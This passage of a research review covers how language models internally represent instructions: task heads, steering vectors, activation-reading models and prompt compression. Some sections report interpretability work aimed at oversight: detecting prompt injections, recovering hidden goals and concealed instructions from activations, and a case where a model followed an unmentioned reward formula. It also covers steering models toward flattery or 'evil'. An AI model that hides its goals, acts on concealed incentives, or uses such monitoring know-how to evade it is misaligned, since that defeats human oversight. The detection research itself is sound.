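Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples don't lead to a common task representation in the form of function vectors, but note that other methods might find one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, report such a representation. They multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix and looked for words that describe the task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one head in layer 16 gives "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". When the task is to name the maker of a product, the same head gives "companies".

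They call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies for a prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on a list of words for the task. It qualifies for a style of prompt if this happens in at least 10% of the prompts in that style. Both thresholds are lenient. Which heads qualify also depends on the word lists, although lists written by other language models led to comparable results. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations when only prompts that the model answered correctly were counted.

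To test whether the heads do the same thing in both cases, which overlap alone doesn't show, Yang and colleagues patched the heads' average outputs into bare queries such as "Japan:" that the model had answered wrongly. They multiplied the outputs by various factors to strengthen the effect. Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy to a similar degree, while outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not. The heads recovered between 10 and 90% of performance depending on the task, so for some tasks most of what the model needs must come from elsewhere.

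The strength of these heads may also explain why equivalent prompts can differ so much in accuracy. For antonyms in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy varied fourfold between prompts. Yang and colleagues found that successful prompts activated more lexical heads than failed ones, and that those heads had larger outputs. When they replaced the heads' outputs in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones, some of the answers became correct, and other heads, which retrieve facts about the query, promoted the right answer more strongly.

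An ambiguous example can activate heads for the wrong task. In one prompt, "Siri" was paired with "Apple" and the missile "Hwasong-6" with "North Korea", and the query was the "Bluesmobile", a car from a film. The model answered "America" instead of the car's maker, Dodge, which was the intended answer. Such prompts activated the heads for "company" less and those for "country" more than prompts with clear examples did.

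The method also works on a less restricted task. Scaling the outputs of the heads for "Python" by a moderate factor made the model write Python instead of JavaScript in 90% of cases. When the factor was too large, the model only repeated the word "Python". Because these effects come from scaled outputs, they show what the heads can cause, which may be more than the heads contribute in an ordinary run.

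### How far the two findings conflict

The 73% overlap and the overlap of four to seven heads out of 20 were measured on different sets of heads. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer and used one list for all tasks. Yang and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, by whether their outputs contain suitable words, which favours heads that respond to the task's meaning rather than the prompt's form. They also found that the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were largely separate from these lexical heads, which matches the division that *Causality ≠ Invariance* found across question formats.

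The findings are compatible unless one takes the earlier result to mean that the model has no common task representation. Yang and colleagues accept that function vectors differ between prompt styles and describe their own heads as part of the mechanism. Most plausibly, both kinds of prompt activate some heads that represent the task in the same way and others that depend on how the prompt presents it. All the tasks in that study have short names, such as "antonym" or "capital", so it is unclear whether the shared representation exists for tasks that no single word describes.

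### When two instructions compete

Real prompts can contain more than one instruction. In a prompt injection attack, for instance, a document the model is supposed to summarise might contain a command to do something else. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, a 2026 workshop paper, trained linear probes at each layer to tell whether a model was carrying out the original task or the injected one. The distinction was decodable and generalized across models and kinds of attack. Adding a single direction derived from this result made models follow the original instruction more often.

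*Who is In Charge?* tested whether adding a vector could make a model favour system instructions over conflicting ones from the user. The vector strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to prefer, and even random directions increased compliance. The vector's success therefore doesn't by itself show that it represents which instruction has authority.

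## How does an instruction change the representation of the text that follows it?

A model may store a summary of an instruction at the full stop that ends it, or represent the task at the colon before the answer. The instruction can also affect how the model represents the text in between, because every later token can attend to it. Suppose a model reads a sad story about a thesis defence after the question "What topic is this text about?" or "What emotion does this text express?" If the question changes how the model encodes the story, the same words will have different activations in the two runs. Otherwise, the activations will be the same, and the model has to pick out "education" or "sadness" from them later.

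### The order of question and text

When the story comes first, its activations are identical under both questions. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, measured how differently the last token then spreads its attention over the text:

difference = ½ Σ |wⱼ(question 1) − wⱼ(question 2)|

Here wⱼ is the share of that attention on word j. In instruction-tuned models, the difference stayed near zero in the early layers and rose between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers. The difference was much smaller in base models. A model can therefore answer either question by attending selectively to the same encoded story.

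A question placed before an image can change how the model encodes the image. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared the states of image tokens in Qwen3-VL 8B when the prompt included a question with their states when the model got only the image. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 with the question after the image, where only the system prompt could cause a difference, and 0.86 with the question before it. Yet the model did worse with the question first, scoring 27.0% instead of 35.1% on the strictest measure of a visual benchmark. Four of the five models tested showed such a loss.

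They attribute the loss to the distance between the question and the answer. With the question last, blocking the final token's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while blocking its attention to the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking attention to the question had almost no effect, while blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. But the image tokens had already attended to the question, so blocking attention to them may also have removed information about the question. Accuracy before blocking was also nearly the same for both orders on this sample (57.6% and 58.8%), so the test is better evidence that information reaches the final token by different routes in the two orders than of what causes the loss.

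Order matters in plain text too. When a multiple-choice prompt gives the answer options before the passage, the options can't attend to the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) replaced the options' states with those from prompts that began with the passage, which raised accuracy by 6.0% on average. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2%.

### Mapping one question's states onto another's

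Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied how complicated the change in a model's internal state is when the question about the same input changes. They used three text datasets with three language models (OPT 2.7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B) and three image datasets with three vision-language models. One text dataset has 1,920 stories, 30 for each combination of eight topics and eight emotions. They saved the state at the last prompt token for every story under each of two questions.

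For each pair of questions, they fitted one map that had to turn every story's state under question A into its state under question B. They tried five classes of map, each of which includes the one before it:

| Map | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | Shifts all states by the same vector |
| Rigid, uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Rotates or reflects the states and changes their overall spread |
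| Rigid, axis scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Stretches each axis separately after the rotation |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Mixes the dimensions in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Bends the space |

Here x is a state under question A, c is a positive number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D is a diagonal matrix, M is any square matrix, and g is a small neural network. For a translation, b is the difference between the average states under questions A and B. For the other maps, a and b are the average states under A and B.

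If the rows of X_A and X_B are the states of held-out stories, the share of the change that map k explains, and its gain over the next simpler map, are

R²ₖ = 1 − ‖X_B − fₖ(X_A)‖² / ‖X_B − X_A‖²

ΔR²ₖ = R²ₖ − R²ₖ₋₁

The change was tiny in early layers and grew with depth, from between 0.0001 and 0.01 of the squared size of the states to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. Translation explained the largest share of the change, especially in the early layers. The other maps added smaller amounts, mostly in the middle and late layers, and the affine map added the most of these. Translation explained less of the change in OPT's early layers than in those of the two newer language models.

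Translation gets a large share partly because the measure counts in full any shift that is the same for all stories, even one that reflects only the wording of the question. The affine map has a simple form but many parameters. For Llama 3 8B, the matrix M has 4,096² entries (about 16.8 million), which Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted to about 1,500 stories with a penalty on large entries. The map's success on held-out stories therefore doesn't mean that a few numbers describe what the instruction does.

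Each map receives only the state under the topic question, so it can't add information about a particular story. If the mapped states group by emotion, the original states already contained the emotion, only less prominently. Luo and Chatziafratis found a similar pattern in text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a text. A linear probe could identify the country in a news article from its embedding with 94 to 96% accuracy, although the embeddings didn't cluster well by country. Weighting the words by a language model's attention under a question about location improved the clustering by 15 to 27 points and barely changed the probe's accuracy.

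### Why a shift can change the answer but not the grouping

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then tested the maps causally by patching the mapped state into the last prompt token of a run with question A, one layer at a time. Translation alone moved many answers towards question B, and each more flexible class of map brought the answers closer to those the model gave when the researchers patched in the real state from question B.

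They also compared the distances between stories with the distances that the emotion labels would predict. By this measure, the affine map was the first to nearly recover the grouping under question B, and the nonlinear map improved on it only a little. The two simplest maps could not have helped, because for any two stories x and y

‖(x + b) − (y + b)‖ = ‖x − y‖

‖c(x − a)Q − c(y − a)Q‖ = c‖x − y‖

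If a map preserves all distances or scales them by the same factor, two sad stories that were far apart compared with other pairs remain so. An affine map can stretch the states along the combination of dimensions that separates sad stories from joyful ones.

The later layers, however, process one story at a time, so their output depends on the position of that story's state in activation space, not on its distance from the states of other stories. Shifting the state can move it to a region where these layers produce an emotion word. They can then get the particular emotion from the state or from the story's own tokens, which the intervention leaves unchanged.

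One set of examples shows what the translation and the rotation each contribute. Question A was "What is the capital of France?" and question B asked how many people were in an image. Without intervention, LLaVA-OneVision answered "Paris" for all seven images. After a translation alone, it answered "two" for all seven, so the translation made the model answer with a number but did not make that number depend on the image. After a rigid map, which combines a translation with a rotation, its answers varied and matched those from the real question-B state for five of the seven images. The rotation kept the relative distances between images, but presumably turned the differences between them towards directions that later layers use for counting. When question A was "Are there people in this image?", translation alone gave the matching count for four of the seven images. These examples are illustrations,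 not a random sample.

The maps also depend partly on the material. In Llama 3, maps fitted to paraphrases of the emotion question worked nearly as well for the original wording, except in the earliest layers. But when Cheng and Kriegeskorte applied a map fitted on the stories to passages in different writing styles, translation explained much less in the deeper layers.

### Does the text itself change, or only the last token?

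Because these states all come from the last token, they can't show whether the story's own tokens changed. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, examined the two separately in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used sentences with labels for sentiment, topic and intent, and measured how easily a linear boundary could separate the categories:

capacity = P / D*

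Capacity is P/D*, where P is the number of categories and D* is roughly the number of dimensions that a random projection of the activations must keep for a linear boundary to separate one category from the rest. With five categories, the capacity is 0.5 if separation requires 10 dimensions and 0.25 if it requires 20.

They compared instructions, demonstrations and soft prompts, which are trained input vectors that don't correspond to any words.

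| Prompt | Average over the sentence's tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Little change | Higher capacity from about layer 8 |
| Demonstrations | Higher capacity in early to middle layers | Higher capacity than with an instruction |
| Soft prompt | Little change in early layers, effects in later layers | Higher capacity in later layers, between the other two |

In this model, an instruction mostly changed what information the last token took from the sentence, while demonstrations also changed how the sentence itself was encoded. Shuffling the labels in the demonstrations had little effect on the representations of the sentence's tokens, and demonstrations of one task also made the categories of other tasks easier to separate in those representations. Demonstrations therefore seem to change the sentence's encoding largely because they show the model similar sentences.

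Better separation between categories didn't guarantee more accurate answers. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the examples, but the final capacity barely varied and was always higher than with an instruction. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the unembedding matrix often failed to map well-separated categories to the right words. Instructions produced less separation but better alignment with the output words, so they led to higher accuracy than small sets of demonstrations.

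The small effect of instructions on the sentence was measured in a base model and may not hold in chat models, because instruction tuning makes attention depend much more on the question. Averaging over the sentence could also hide a large change at a few tokens. The geometric effect also depends on the kind of context. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that context consistently straightened the path of Gemma 2's representations in natural text and grid tasks, but not in question answering or tasks with a few examples.

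Probing results are even less consistent. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) placed texts in 26 templates, which included task questions, lists of random words and the bare text. They expected a question about sentiment, for example, to make sentiment easier for a linear probe to read. In BERT, nearly any prompt, even random words, improved probing for toxicity and sentiment, while in GPT-2 every kind of prompt tended to hurt. Even relevant prompts did not significantly improve probing for topics in BERT.

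These models are small and had no instruction tuning, so they may simply not follow such questions well. The method also misses one kind of effect. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy embedded the prompt and the text separately and averaged the two vectors, which in effect shifts all the texts by the same amount. The differences between prompts then disappeared. A linear probe with weights w and offset k can absorb any such shift:

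w·(x + b) + k = w·x + (w·b + k)

Translation, a uniform shift of the representations, explained most of the change in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments, but a probe trained separately for each prompt can't detect it. An instruction could therefore change the model's answer without making any category easier to probe.

### Strong effects at a few tokens

An instruction also continues to act while the model writes its answer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had models write replies under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and then ran the same replies without it. The effect of the instruction at token i is

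Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction)

Activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations, usually adds the same vector αz at every token. This would match the instruction's effect only if every Δᵢ had the same direction and length. In Llama 3.2 3B, the lengths varied widely. The effect was strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery, and weak at many other tokens.

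Their alternative, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps one direction per layer but computes a separate strength for each token from its own activation:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + α λ(hᵢ) z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

If w·h + b is 2.5 at a full stop and −1 in the middle of a phrase, PSR adds 2.5αz at the full stop and nothing in the middle of the phrase. PSR makes the addition depend on the token's state because, in attention, that state determines the token's query vector and therefore how much information the token takes from the instruction.

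Heyman and Vandeputte trained w, b and z in two ways. One minimises the squared difference between the edited activations and the activations the instruction produces. The other maximises the probability of the reply the model wrote under the instruction, without requiring the activations to match. They kept only coherent replies that followed the instruction, so PSR can in principle outperform the prompts it imitates.

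The table shows how strongly replies expressed three traits (evil, flattery and making things up) on a scale up to 100, at the same coherence as prompted replies. All its steering methods used the squared-difference objective.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
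| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength by token clearly helps when steering one layer, but constant vectors do about as well when steering all layers, so uneven strength isn't essential for producing these traits. The network seems to correct some of the mismatch. For flattery in Llama 3.2 3B, a constant vector at one layer made the activations there less like the prompted ones than no steering did, but the activations in later layers became more like the prompted ones. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also makes the strength depend on context, because a fixed strength may not work on new prompts.

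Format instructions show the limits of both methods. With a constant vector at one layer, four models followed 11–19% of these instructions, barely more than the 7–12% they followed without steering. The models followed 55–66% with PSR at one layer and 62–86% when prompted. Both steering methods were trained on the replies. When Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained PSR to match the activations, compliance fell to 22–48%, and for several kinds of instruction the match hardly improved during training. They infer that one direction can't reproduce the effect of these instructions. This is consistent with the affine maps, where mixing dimensions recovered structure that a shift could not. Some of the instructions also contain a variable, such as the number of sections to write, which a single learned direction cannot represent.

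## Can the instructions be read back in words from activations?

A linear probe can only choose among labels that a researcher has listed in advance, such as "capitals" and "currencies". Real prompts often contain several unlisted instructions, perhaps a tone, a length limit and a topic to avoid. To recover these, researchers use a second language model, usually a copy of the first, that takes activations as input and describes them in words. The second model can recover much of a prompt, but it is less clear how much of its description comes from the activations, and whether the first model was following the instructions described.

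### Inserting an activation into a new prompt

Patchscopes, a 2024 method, needs no training if the reader is a copy of the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher saves the activation of one token and uses it to overwrite the activation of a token in an interpretation prompt, such as "The name of the city is". The reader then continues the text. To look for a task, one could insert the activation from the end of an instruction about capitals into "The assistant has to" and see whether the reader continues with "name capital cities".

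Nobody knows in advance which layer of the reader is best for inserting the activation, so the usual evaluation tries every layer and counts an answer as correct if it appears in any of the outputs. That means 32 attempts at each question for Llama 3.1 8B. Patchscopes also gives the reader a kind of input it never received in training. Barez and colleagues describe fine-tuning the reader as a way to address this.

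### Training a reader to answer questions

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a reader on activations from runs with a known instruction. They put an instruction, for example to act like a pirate, before an ordinary message and ran the target model. GPT then wrote questions and answers about the instruction. The reader, a copy of the target model, received the activations and a question, and fine-tuning raised the probability of the answer's tokens a₁, a₂ and so on:

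loss = −Σ log P(aₜ | activations, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The activations in the dataset can come from the instruction itself, from the user's message after it, or from the message and the reply. When they come from the user's message alone, the reader can't answer unless those activations contain information about the instruction.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two kinds of training data to this set. The first is yes/no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. In the second, the reader gets the activations of up to 20 tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them. This task needs no labels. The three sets together have about a million examples.

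The reader's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and the question. After the reader's second layer, each activation vᵢ is added to the state hᵢ at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

One of their tests used versions of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to decode instructions written in base64, which encodes text as seemingly random characters, and to follow them without revealing them. The oracle identified the hidden instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. A method that only prompted the model did better than both.

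### Rebuilding the activation from its description

A question can suggest its own answer, and a researcher has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems by training two models together. A verbalizer receives a single activation h and writes a description z of it. A reconstructor receives only the description and has to produce the original activation. Both models are trained to lower

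loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Copies of the target model produced nonsense when trained this way from the start, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the underlying texts. They report that the share of variance explained was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. A reconstructor that always gave the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

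The loss rewards a description for identifying the activation, whether or not it is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a historical chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The name is wrong, but it still gives the reconstructor the text's approximate topic. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable.

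More training doesn't necessarily help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Chen's *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but contained more unsupported details as training continued. In Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), results on every evaluation improved early in training, but longer training could lower results on some auditing tasks.

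### Recovering a whole list of instructions

None of these readers was trained to list everything a prompt asks for. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, call this task instruction set retrieval. Their target model, Qwen3.5 9B, answers a prompt, and they save the residual stream after layer 16 at the last 128 tokens of the response. The reader gets neither the prompt's text nor the activations at its tokens, so it depends on information that attention carried from the prompt into the response tokens, or on what can be inferred from the response itself.

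The reader uses the target model's frozen weights, with LoRA adapters trained to turn activations into text. A learned matrix maps each of the 128 activations to a vector that the reader takes as input in place of a token embedding. The reader then writes a list of instructions without being given a question.

Training used about 280,000 prompts, mostly ordinary chat requests, with some that stack several explicit constraints. Qwen3.5 9B also wrote the reference lists from the text of the prompts. In a manual check of 180 items from these lists, 176 were correct. The reader first learned to reproduce the lists word for word, which penalises correct paraphrases. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for the content of its lists, as judged by another language model. If a prompt has n reference instructions and the reader lists m items, the measures are

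coverage = (reference instructions that the list recovers) / n

hallucination = (listed items without support) / m

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

The length penalty is 0.15 for each item above 1.5n or below 0.5n. Suppose a prompt has six instructions, and the reader lists four of them plus one it invented. Coverage is 0.67, hallucination is 0.2, there is no length penalty, and the reward is 0.59. For each set of activations, the reader wrote six lists, and training made the lists with above-average rewards more likely.

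The test set has 1,000 prompts in four equal groups: simple requests, prompts with constraints on role, style or format, prompts where the system prompt gives the model a goal that it should hide from the user, and prompts with instructions injected into documents or tool outputs. The training data had no examples of hidden goals or injected instructions.

PRISM's average reward was 0.754, compared with 0.532 for the best earlier method, an activation oracle retrained on the same model. The first version of the paper reported 0.736 for PRISM, and the coverage figures below come from that version. The first column of results is for GPT-5.5, which read the response text and had no access to activations.

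| Setting | Response text only | LatentQA | Activation oracle | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 91.9% | 76.7% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Constraints | 44.4% | 31.1% | 39.8% | 73.8% |
| Hidden goals | 46.1% | 36.6% | 41.7% | 60.1% |
| Injected instructions | 53.6% | 32.5% | 42.9% | 67.1% |
| Average | 59.0% | 44.2% | 53.6% | 74.5% |

Gressel and colleagues don't break the results down by the exact number of instructions, but the simple requests contain a single task, while the main examples have roughly five to seven constraints. With six constraints, coverage of 73.8% would mean PRISM recovered between four and five of them, and the activation oracle's 39.8% would mean two or three. The older readers tended to summarise the main request and leave out the rest.

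Most of PRISM's lead came from supervised training on lists, which gave an average reward of 0.653. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 0.736, and the gain was largest on injected instructions. These gains suggest that the activations in the earlier experiments contained more of the prompt than the older readers had learned to recover.

Instructions also remained recoverable long after the prompt ended. Coverage was 81.7% for responses of up to 128 tokens and still 72.6% for responses of 1,025 to 2,048 tokens, although the reader received only the last 128. This fits the earlier finding that a task can be decoded at tokens whose states can't set the task by themselves.

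The 2.0% hallucination rate in the revised version leaves out errors of detail, because the judge counts an item as supported if the prompt, the reference list or the response contains the same type of constraint, even if the details differ. If a prompt asks for three paragraphs and the reader reports five, the error lowers the list's coverage but doesn't count as a hallucination. Because one judge had supplied the training rewards, Gressel and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 score the same lists. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, PRISM's coverage was 73.5% instead of 76.7% and its hallucination rate was 5.1%, but the ranking of the methods didn't change.

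### Do the readers need the activations?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues object that a reader may do well even if its answers reveal nothing about the target model. They re-examined an earlier test in which the reader has to supply a fact about something in the text, such as the currency of the United States. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and a reader trained with the LatentQA method both averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, the LatentQA reader 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

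They then tested whether the readers could be working from a reconstruction of the text. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to turn layer 15 activations back into the original words, then gave its output and the question to an ordinary Llama model. With the activations of all tokens, the six results again averaged 64%. The trained reader did somewhat better on facts about athletes, but recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge could explain its overall success. With a single token's activation, the reconstructions were worse, and this two-step method matched Patchscopes on only about half of the tasks, though it did better than Patchscopes when Patchscopes also had only one attempt.

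Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people to separate the target model's knowledge from the reader's. The trained reader named a person's country correctly 72% of the time when the countries fitted the names, but 3% of the time when the countries were shuffled among the people. The target model had learned the shuffled facts, so the reader's answers were evidently based on the names. In a third version, with invented names and invented attributes, both kinds of reader scored zero.

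In the reverse case, the reader had information about the invented people and the target model didn't, so a faithful reader should have found nothing. The trained reader still gave the "correct" attribute 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the rest must have come from information the reader already had.

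Readers can also recover information that is not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested versions of Gemma 2 9B that had been trained to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. Their oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. The secret words were ordinary ones, such as "moon", that were already in the oracle's vocabulary. That may explain why it could sometimes name them while the other readers failed on invented attributes.

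Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found another example in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before the prompt gave any plausible reason to. These descriptions led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The training data independently confirmed the descriptions, which is better evidence than their plausibility alone.

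### What the objection means for instructions

Recovering the input from activations is a success here, because the question is whether the activations contain the instructions. It would be a failure for a researcher trying to learn what the model knows, since they already have the input. Recovery would also be useful for soft prompts, which people can't read. But it is still a weak result, because different prompts almost surely produce different states anyway, and a reader model with nine billion parameters can extract far more from those states than a linear probe can.

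The objection does apply to PRISM in another form. Its activations come from the response, so the response, rather than the prompt, could give the answer away. If a model has written a polite email, anyone can guess that the user asked for one. In the table, GPT-5.5 covered an average of 59.0% of the instructions from the response alone, more than either of the older readers covered from activations. The older readers' scores therefore give little reason to think that they found anything the response didn't already show.

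PRISM covered 15.5 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 in the first version and 17.7 more in the revised one. The lead was largest for constraints, perhaps because many of them, such as an instruction to avoid a topic, leave no visible trace in the text. PRISM covered 74.0% of the hidden goals and injected instructions, excluding the ordinary parts of those prompts, while GPT-5.5 covered 54.6%.

This comparison doesn't isolate what the activations add, because GPT-5.5 is a different model and PRISM had learned from 280,000 examples what kinds of instructions to expect and how to phrase them. A fairer baseline would be Qwen3.5 9B trained on the response texts in the same way. Comparing rewards instead of coverage would exaggerate PRISM's advantage. GPT-5.5's average reward was only 0.361, but it had no hallucinations, so the length penalty accounts for the whole gap between its reward and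 its coverage. On simple requests the penalty averaged 0.52, equivalent to about three and a half surplus items per list.

### Recovered instructions are not always followed

Gressel and colleagues describe their aim as recovering the instructions that currently steer the model, but PRISM also recovers instructions that the model refuses to follow. They also tested it on two public collections of harmful or deceptive requests, which Qwen3.5 9B almost always refused. PRISM still recovered 68.8% of the instructions in one collection and 63.8% in the other. These instructions did influence the response, since they caused the refusal. Recovering them helps a monitor that looks for attempted misuse, but the list of recovered instructions alone doesn't show which ones the model followed and which it rejected.

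Only an intervention can make that distinction, and natural language autoencoders can be used to build one from a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the formula's last token. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's state at that token.

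The model then gave odd numbers more often than when a random vector was added. The edit contained no request for odd numbers, so the change is hard to explain as simply promoting certain words. It is evidence that the state at this token carried information about the reward and that the model used it. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In another test, they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description. Adding the resulting vector changed the rhyme only about half the time, and replacing the whole state with the reconstructed one had no effect in Opus 4.6. A description can therefore be accurate enough to identify what a state contains but too imprecise for a state reconstructed from it to replace the original.

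## Can one vector computed from the prompt replace the prompt?

An activation can contain enough information for a reader to list a prompt's instructions and still fail to make the model follow them. Ardoin and colleagues tested whether a single vector could make the model follow an instruction. They computed this "patch vector" from the instruction's activations and inserted it into a run without the instruction. Hendel and colleagues had done something similar with demonstrations, copying each vector unchanged from examples of the task they were testing. A general compressor, however, has to work for any prompt, including prompts for tasks outside its training data.

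### A weighted sum of activations

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. For an instruction about capitals, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model reads the instruction, and the experimenter saves the activation hᵢ of every token at layer 12.
2. A small network M looks at each activation separately and gives it a weight, wᵢ = M(hᵢ).
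3. The experimenter adds up the weighted activations to get the patch vector, v = Σ wᵢhᵢ.
4. In a new run, the system message contains only a placeholder token and the user message contains only "Italy". The patch vector overwrites the placeholder's state at layer 2, and the model continues from there.

The placeholder is the Unicode replacement character, which has little meaning of its own. Training adjusts M to raise the probability of the right answer, here "Rome", and leaves the language model unchanged. M has about 11 million parameters but outputs only one number per token, so it can only mix the activations that the instruction produced.

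Ardoin and colleagues compared this with a transformer compressor, a small two-layer model that reads all the activations together and outputs the patch vector directly. The compressor is more flexible, but it can also learn a suitable vector for each training task and store it in its weights.

Both compressors were trained on eight tasks: capitals, ISO country codes, continents, currencies, the years of events, the creators of artworks, antonyms and English-to-French translation. Each task had ten instructions and about 100 queries for training, and another ten instructions and 20 queries for testing. Three more tasks appeared only in the final test: French-to-English translation, the symbols of chemical elements, and addition.

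### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The last two columns of the table give the gap recovered.

| Method | Training set | Test set | Unseen tasks | Gap recovered, test set | Gap recovered, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder only | 32.55% | 34.03% | 18.45% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer compressor | 88.87% | 70.63% | 43.89% | 69% | 33% |
| Weighted sum | 89.23% | 85.35% | 63.01% | 97% | 58% |
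| Full prompt | 85.75% | 86.92% | 94.95% | 100% | 100% |

The weighted sum scored 1.57 percentage points lower than the full prompt on the test set. The paper's abstract reports this loss as "under 2%", but it applies only to new wordings and new queries of the eight training tasks. The loss was 31.94 points on the three unseen tasks. The model did better on these tasks than on the training tasks when it could read the instruction, so they were not harder for it.

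The weighted sum is therefore partly a general compressor and partly fitted to eight tasks. Recovering 58% of the gap on new tasks is still substantial, because M had no examples of them and could only choose among activations. The transformer compressor did as well in training but much worse on both tests, which suggests that it overfit the training set.

On the training set, both compressors scored higher than the full prompt. A vector can't contain more of the instruction than the full prompt does, so some of the accuracy must come from what the compressors learned about the expected answers.

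The scoring is also lenient, because an answer counts as correct if the target string appears anywhere in the output, ignoring case. A model that has seen only "Italy" may describe the country and mention Rome or Europe in passing. For the ISO code of France, the word "France" would be enough, since it contains "fr". This leniency probably accounts for some of the 34% that the model scored with only the placeholder. Subtracting that score removes much of the effect, but a patch vector could still raise the score merely by making the model write more about the query.

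### Compressing a question

With ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the compressor gets a different prompt for each question. Ardoin and colleagues compressed the question, such as "Which object is attracted to a magnet?", into one vector and gave the model only the four options and an instruction to reply with a letter as text. With the weighted sum, Llama 3.1 8B answered 93% of the training questions and 77% of the test questions correctly. With the transformer compressor, it answered 87% and 48% correctly.

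Guessing would give about 25%. If that were the score without the question, and the full prompt gave at most 100%, the weighted sum would have recovered at least

(77 − 25) / (100 − 25) ≈ 69%

of the gap on the test questions. A single vector can therefore transfer the content of a short question as well as the choice between a few tasks.

However, the vector might not transfer the whole question. If it conveyed only "magnet", the model could still choose an iron nail over a wooden spoon, a glass bottle and a plastic cup. Questions that depend on negation or word order would better test how much detail the vector contains. The experiments used only short prompts that mostly call for stored knowledge, so they provide little evidence about long system prompts or instructions that require reasoning.

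### From a middle layer to an early one

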